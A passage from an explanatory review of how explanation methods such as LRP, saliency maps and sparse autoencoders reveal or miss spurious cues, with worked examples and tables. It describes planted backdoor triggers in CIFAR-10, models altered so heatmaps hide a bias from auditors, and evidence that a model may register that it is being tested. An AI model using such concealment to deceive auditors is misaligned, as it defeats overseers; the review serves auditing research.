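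The researchers then generated pictures that contained these cues but no ox. When the pictures contained only one cue (a person, a palm tree or a cart), the network's ox scores were easy to distinguish from those for real oxen, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three cues together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of the pictures. The combined cues therefore affect the network's predictions, though placing "ox" in the top five is a weaker effect than making it the top prediction.

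The names that SemanticLens gives to neurons need checking too. The paper describes neuron 179 in one layer as responding both to long fur and to Indian people. This may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both. The foundation model that supplies the names may also rely on cues of its own. If it emphasises text and faces as CLIP does, it could name a neuron after a caption or a bystander in the crops.

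Switching off the neurons that respond to a cue can also fail to stop a network from relying on it. In a network for detecting melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer because they responded to plasters, rulers, reddish skin and similar artifacts. The network remained highly sensitive to the artifacts, and adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on other lesions by over 20%. Retraining the network on images with artifacts pasted in at random worked much better.

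### Gender in a classifier of occupations

Removing features worked better in an experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a classifier on the model to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. They trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender would predict the label perfectly, and then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

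The neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

$$a = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength for the current input. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the sum misses. DictXAI applies a similar idea to the images themselves.

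To find the features the classifier relied on, the researchers estimated how much its error would change if they set each feature to zero. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for each feature, so they approximated it with gradients. For example, if a feature has a strength of 2 and the gradient of the error is −0.3, removing the feature changes the error by about $-0.3 \times (0 - 2) = 0.6$. This is an increase, so the feature was helping the classifier. The researchers used a form of integrated gradients to make the estimates more accurate.

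This left 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the job. Some of these made words associated with women more likely. The researchers removed the 55 features and, in a further version, retrained the classifier on the original biographies.

They scored each classifier by how often its answers matched the person's profession, how often they matched the person's gender (counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female), and its lowest accuracy across the four groups. A classifier that ignores gender matches it 50% of the time.

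| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

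These figures imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. After removal and retraining, it was right about 95% of the first group and 91% of the second. The retrained classifier did not go back to using gender, even though gender still predicted the label perfectly in the biographies.

Marks and colleagues present this as a way to remove a cue without knowing beforehand what it is. The procedure does not require that knowledge, but they had planted the cue themselves and so knew what it was when they judged the features. Giving the 67 features to people who did not know the cue was gender would be a better test. The classifier also chose between only two occupations. Using the method on a larger model would first require training autoencoders for it, which takes a lot of computation.

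It is unclear why removal worked so much better here than in the melanoma network. One possible reason is that the autoencoders covered every layer of the language model and separated its features more cleanly, whereas the 40 neurons came from a single layer.

### Explanations in words

People had to read examples to interpret the features in the occupation classifier. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe a model's activations in English. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short phrases, and a second copy, the reconstructor, turns the phrases back into an activation. Training rewards the two copies when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

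The method has helped researchers find a fault in training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. The researchers searched the fine-tuning data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated responses.

Šekrst and Geld object that a successful reconstruction does not show that a description explains anything. For example, a description might link an activation to words such as "sorry" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The claim about softening bad news could then be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording does not make the reconstruction less accurate.

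Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested what affects the score by deleting individual claims from the descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is some evidence that accuracy matters. But false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. All of these claims were about the text the model had read, not what it was doing with the text. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

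The strongest evidence for the descriptions comes from interventions. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme, one description mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal link, but point out that the reconstruction score had not shown one.

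They propose routinely running this kind of test on a sample of the claims about what activations do. Someone would edit each claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it changes, the difference can be used to steer the model, and the model's behaviour will show whether the claim was right.

The developers already advise users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means, so the disagreement is mainly about claims that are hard to check. One is that a model believes it is being tested. The descriptions include this claim more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld argue that the same pattern would appear if the activation merely responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. A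 natural-looking request that mentions in passing that it is part of a test would help separate these possibilities, because an activation that represents a belief about being tested should respond to that remark even when the formatting contains no clues.

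## Tests with planted cues: what explanations miss

The cases so far show that explanations can reveal cues, but not how often they fail to, because researchers can report only the cues they noticed. A method that led them to 20 cues may have missed none or 200.

Researchers can count an explanation method's failures by planting an artifact in the training data and using an intervention test to check whether the model has learned it. The method's failure is a miss if it doesn't reveal a cue the model has learned, and a false alarm if it points to the cue in a model that ignores it. The hint pixels planted in Pong stood out clearly in the saliency maps, but the researchers in that study already knew where to look.

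### Huskies and wolves

The best-known planted cue is the snow in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a logistic regression to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an early layer of Google's pretrained Inception network. They chose the 20 training photographs so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

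The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right, and in the other two the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations of the same ten predictions.

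| Students (of 27) | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 | 25 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the test was fairly easy. Almost half the students suspected from the photographs alone that the classifier used the snow, and being asked how it worked prompted them to look for a trick. They also did not rate a sound classifier, so it is unclear whether explanations would have lowered their trust in one too.

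Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would notice. Later papers often cite it as if it were an accidental discovery. Delzer and Bender, for example, list it beside the horse tag as a popular example of spurious correlations in image classification.

The researchers also studied a natural artifact in a collection of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, whose headers and author names reveal the topic. They trained one classifier on the full posts and another on posts with many of these features removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new set of religious web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers who compared explanations of the two usually picked the one that did better on the web pages. Their task was easier than an auditor's, because an auditor usually has only one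 model and no better one to compare it with.

### A backdoor and an artifact in CIFAR-10

How experimenters plant a cue affects how easy it is to find. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to training images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. The trained model then gives that label to almost any image with the trigger. By contrast, an artifact like the horse tag appears on images that do belong to the class.

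Anders and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the same grey patch for both. This was the experiment in which an outlier detector separated the backdoor images perfectly but hardly did better than chance on real aeroplanes with a patch. The detector, which Tran and colleagues had designed for backdoors, takes the activations $a(x_i)$ of all the images with one label. It computes their average $\bar{a}$ and the direction $v$ in which they vary most, then scores each image by

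$$s_i = \big((a(x_i) - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose one activation responds to wings and another to the patch. Among real aeroplanes, the wing activation ranges from 2 to 8, while a patch raises the patch activation from 0 to 1. Because the wing activation varies most, aeroplanes with unusually strong or weak wing activations get the highest scores, with or without a patch.

A frog with a patch and the label "aeroplane", by contrast, has no wings, and the network has to classify it as an aeroplane despite its frog features. The response to the patch therefore has to be strong, say 10. If a tenth of the images with this label are such frogs, the activations vary most in a direction that separates frogs from aeroplanes, and the frogs get the highest scores. The detector finds images that don't belong in the class, so it misses aeroplanes with a patch.

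The experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it. Anders and colleagues patched a quarter of the aeroplanes in one case and a tenth of the whole training set in the other, so the two cues were not equally common. They also don't report testing whether the network had learned to use the patch on real aeroplanes. If it had not, the detector had little to find. Even so, success with backdoors is poor evidence that a method will find artifacts.

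### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues did check what the networks had learned in a second trial, which used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made ten versions of the data, each with 20% of the images of one digit coloured and all other images left white, and trained a network on each version. They then coloured every validation image and counted how often each network answered with the digit that had been coloured in its training data. On uncoloured images, the networks were right 98% to 99% of the time.

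To see whether explanations revealed the colour, they clustered the LRP heatmaps for each digit with SpRAy and computed the separability score $\tau$.

| Digit with coloured images | Network used the colour | Heatmaps separated |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 7, 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | No |
| 1 | Little | Yes |
| 2, 4 | Hardly or not at all | No |

The heatmaps for the digit 5 did not separate either, but the researchers do not say whether that network used the colour. SpRAy identified five of the six networks that clearly used it. The researchers used the same score on ImageNet, but they could not make such a count there because nobody knew which classes contained artifacts.

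Someone searching for an unknown cue would probably do worse. Anders and colleagues knew there were two kinds of image, so they asked for exactly two groups. They also kept the red, green and blue parts of each heatmap separate. Researchers often add these parts together for display, which could hide a cue that consists only of colour.

The intervention test also has a weakness, because a set of entirely coloured digits is unfamiliar to the network. Even the network for the digit 2 lost accuracy on this set, though it did not particularly favour the answer "2". How often a network chose the planted digit is therefore better evidence than how much accuracy it lost.

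### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran the most thorough of these tests. One of their tasks was to estimate bone age, in five stages from infancy to after puberty, from X-rays of children's hands. The others were to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three cues in a single class of the training images:

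- a hospital tag reading "MGH", which they added to the hand X-rays of children before puberty
- a pattern of vertical stripes
- a blurred background, which is hard to see

To check whether a model had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, they classed the model as relying on the cue. They classed a model as normal if the share was below 10% for every cue and class.

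They then compared heatmaps from both kinds of model using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For two small patches $A$ and $B$ with average brightness $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{c + 2ab}{c + a^2 + b^2} \times \frac{d + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{d + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

where $c$ and $d$ are small constants, "var" is the variance within a patch and "cov" is the covariance between the two. Adebayo and colleagues interpret values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

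The table compares each method's heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient backwards.

| Method | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
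| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it. But the heatmaps of models that ignored the tag were also fairly similar to the ideal heatmap. With the plain gradient on dogs, they were even more similar. A person who saw a bright tag in such a heatmap could easily conclude that a sound model was defective.

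SSIM probably exaggerates these false alarms. Two blank patches with the same brightness have an SSIM of 1, and the ideal heatmap is blank except for the tag. Any heatmap with large blank areas will therefore score as somewhat similar to it, even if the relevance lies outside the tag. The share of relevance on the tag would be a more direct measure.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on it, even when the researchers knew it was there. A heatmap can mark the background as relevant but cannot show that the blur is the reason.

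Adebayo and colleagues also tested two methods that do not produce heatmaps. Concept activation vectors revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when they included the cue among the concepts to test. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for defective and normal models were too similar to tell apart. The second method, influence functions, estimates which training images most affected a prediction. For a test image with the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had the cue if the model relied on it. This worked for all three cues, but someone still had to choose a test image with the cue.

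### Suspected and unknown cues

To simulate an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the cue and compared the heatmaps from a defective model with those from a normal one. If the two sets look alike, a user can't detect the defect from them. For the bone-age tag, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods, which is a weak similarity by the researchers' own standard. The heatmaps therefore did differ, but two sound networks trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps, and nothing in the difference points to a hospital tag as the cause.

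This definition of "unknown" is strict, since someone who examines the training data may come across images with the cue. About a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse photographs had a tag, so the chance of seeing at least one tag in 20 randomly chosen photographs is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. For a cue in 1% of the images, the chance is 18%. SpRAy can help with rare cues because it covers the whole class.

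The researchers also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them that the model might rely on spurious cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
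|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been told about possible cues and saw the concept activation results rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods were effective for people who had not been told. That is true if success means rejecting the model, but SmoothGrad and concept activation lowered the median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, while the normal model stayed at 4. The explanations seem to have made people doubt the defective model, but not enough to reject it.

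These results agree with those of the husky study, where the photographs themselves made many students suspect snow. Neither study tested LRP. Adebayo and colleagues cite a separate study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation method on this task. The score can measure how much information about a cue the explanations contain, but not whether a person would notice it.

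### Detection tests from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods use language or audio models to describe possible cues in words, so that a person does not have to recognise them in a heatmap. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested one such method on sound recordings with five planted cues. The classifiers learned four of the cues, and the method described three of those clearly but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a cue.

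This counts as finding three cues or four, depending on what an engineer could do with the vague description. Someone who heard the recordings might recognise the wind, but software that removed all continuous sounds could also remove useful ones. Four learned cues are also too few to estimate the long-run success rate precisely. If three count as found, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

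*UNMASK* (2026) starts with the data instead of the model's decisions. A language model receives batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter for the task. For each pattern, it writes a true-or-false test that software can run on any text, which makes it easy to count how often the pattern occurs with each label. A second language model then edits the texts to check whether the classifier responds to the pattern. The search can only cover patterns that the first model proposes, so a planted cue that is hard to put into words would be a useful test of the method.

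*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) studied how common a cue has to be before a model relies on it. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 images of dogs, ships and cars, and put a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog images. As the share of dogs with a patch grew, the networks recognised fewer ships with a patch and fewer dogs without one. The researchers applied their explanation method to the ships with a patch, so they were again testing a cue they already suspected.

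### LRP rules that ignore later layers

An explanation can also miss a cue because it describes the model incorrectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed checking for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. The weights contain what the network has learned, so replacing them should change the explanation. They randomized the layers one at a time, and also cumulatively from last to first.

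Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps after they randomised the last layer, which determines the network's answer. Several LRP rules had a similar problem, including the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The paper also reports a bug in the 2018 study's code that had made the guided backpropagation heatmaps stay the same when earlier layers were randomised.

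This rule passes back only positive contributions. At each layer, it multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the matrix for every layer is

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

LRP might start with all the relevance on the first neuron, $(1, 0)$, to explain one class, and all of it on the second, $(0, 1)$, to explain another.

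| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 6 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.571, 0.429) |

The two explanations become almost identical, because each layer reduces the difference between them to 30% of what it was. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of such matrices generally behave this way, even when the matrices differ from layer to layer, as they do in a real network. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. The basic LRP rule keeps them and avoids the problem, but the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ still has it.

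In one example, a VGG-16 network received a picture of a cat and a dog. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the heatmap for "Persian cat" was almost the same as the one for "King Charles spaniel". Heatmaps for different classes were also nearly the same in a network with only six layers.

The Atari heatmaps used this rule except in the lowest layer, where a weights-only rule also produced no negative relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues' main network had five layers. The top two were fully connected, and explanations converge fastest in layers of that type. Sixt and colleagues did not test game-playing agents, but the Atari heatmaps may have been much the same whichever action LRP started from. If so, they show what the early layers detected, not necessarily what the predicted reward depended on.

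This is another reason to doubt the interpretation of the Breakout tunnel. The growing relevance above the wall could mean that the network had learned to detect gaps there, whether or not they raised its prediction. This doubt applies less to the lack of relevance on the pinball flippers, because later layers cannot use something that the early layers barely respond to. To check, a researcher could start LRP from random values instead of the chosen action and see whether the heatmap changes.

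The age study used a mixture of rules, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule below. Sixt and colleagues found that heatmaps from such a mixture responded to changes in VGG-16's later layers, but mainly by making broad areas stronger or weaker, and could not highlight different details within an area. In ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem. The horse-tag result does not depend on this, since the Fisher vector model has no deep stack of layers and removing the tag changed its prediction.

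### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation tests are a poor way to rank explanation methods. Their first objection is that the tests favour noisy methods. Two random heatmaps have a covariance of about zero, which makes the second factor in the SSIM formula tiny, so the maps count as very different. A method that produced only noise would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why gradient-based methods do well on these tests.

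The second objection is that randomising the top of a network changes the heatmap less than one might expect. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so the lake should stay irrelevant in the heatmap. Strong activations also tend to remain important. For example, one of two equally large groups of neurons might have activations at least ten times as strong as the other's. If random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%.

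Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed closely correlated with the original scores, so a faithful heatmap should hardly change.

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by occlusion. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 most relevant regions with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how fast the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, which is almost the reverse of the ranking by randomisation. They acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect too, because it produces unnatural images and the result depends on how one alters them.

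These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. But they do not rebut the example of the cat and the dog, in which the network was intact and only the class to be explained changed. The occlusion test does not rebut it either, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a method that highlighted that object for every class would do well. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations, and suggest using the weight-changing test only to establish whether there is any effect.

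Other results suggest caution about the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) found that its outcome depends on the task and data. On tasks designed to control for this, guided backpropagation passed as well as the ordinary gradient did. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that heatmaps from guided backpropagation and similar methods represent the information a network uses rather than how much each pixel contributed. It also notes that these methods have helped to find spurious correlations. An unfaithful heatmap can still suggest a correct hypothesis, which an intervention test can confirm, but a heatmap that misses a cue gives researchers no reason to test for it.

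### Networks altered to give misleading heatmaps

The planted cues above were hidden only from the person looking for them. A model's owner could also alter the model so that explanations conceal a cue. Suppose a classifier's score is simply $x_1$, the strength of a tag, and a certain border pixel $x_2$ has the value 1 in every real photograph. The owner could change the score to

$$g(x) = x_1 + 100(x_2 - 1)$$

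Every real photograph gets the same score as before, because the second term is zero. But the gradient is now 1 for the tag and 100 for the border pixel, and LRP's basic rule would also give the pixel a relevance of 100. The heatmap highlights the border, although the tag alone still determines the score.

A careless intervention test would seem to confirm the false explanation. Setting the border pixel to 0 lowers the score by 100, but only because no real photograph has that value there. Editing the tag out of a photograph without changing the border would show that the score depends on the tag, since the score would fall to 0.

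Sixt and colleagues cite two studies that manipulated explanations. Viering and colleagues could make Grad-CAM produce arbitrary heatmaps by slightly changing a network's design. Slack and colleagues built a biased classifier whose bias LIME and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, failed to reveal. A classifier that detects LIME's altered copies of an input can give harmless answers for them while still giving biased answers for real inputs.

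Nobody has suggested that the horse, face or Atari models were altered in this way. The risk is greater when a company has to show an auditor that its model does not use a forbidden feature. The auditor can test this claim directly by running the model on realistic pairs of inputs, with and without the feature, but would have to trust the company if it provided only heatmaps.
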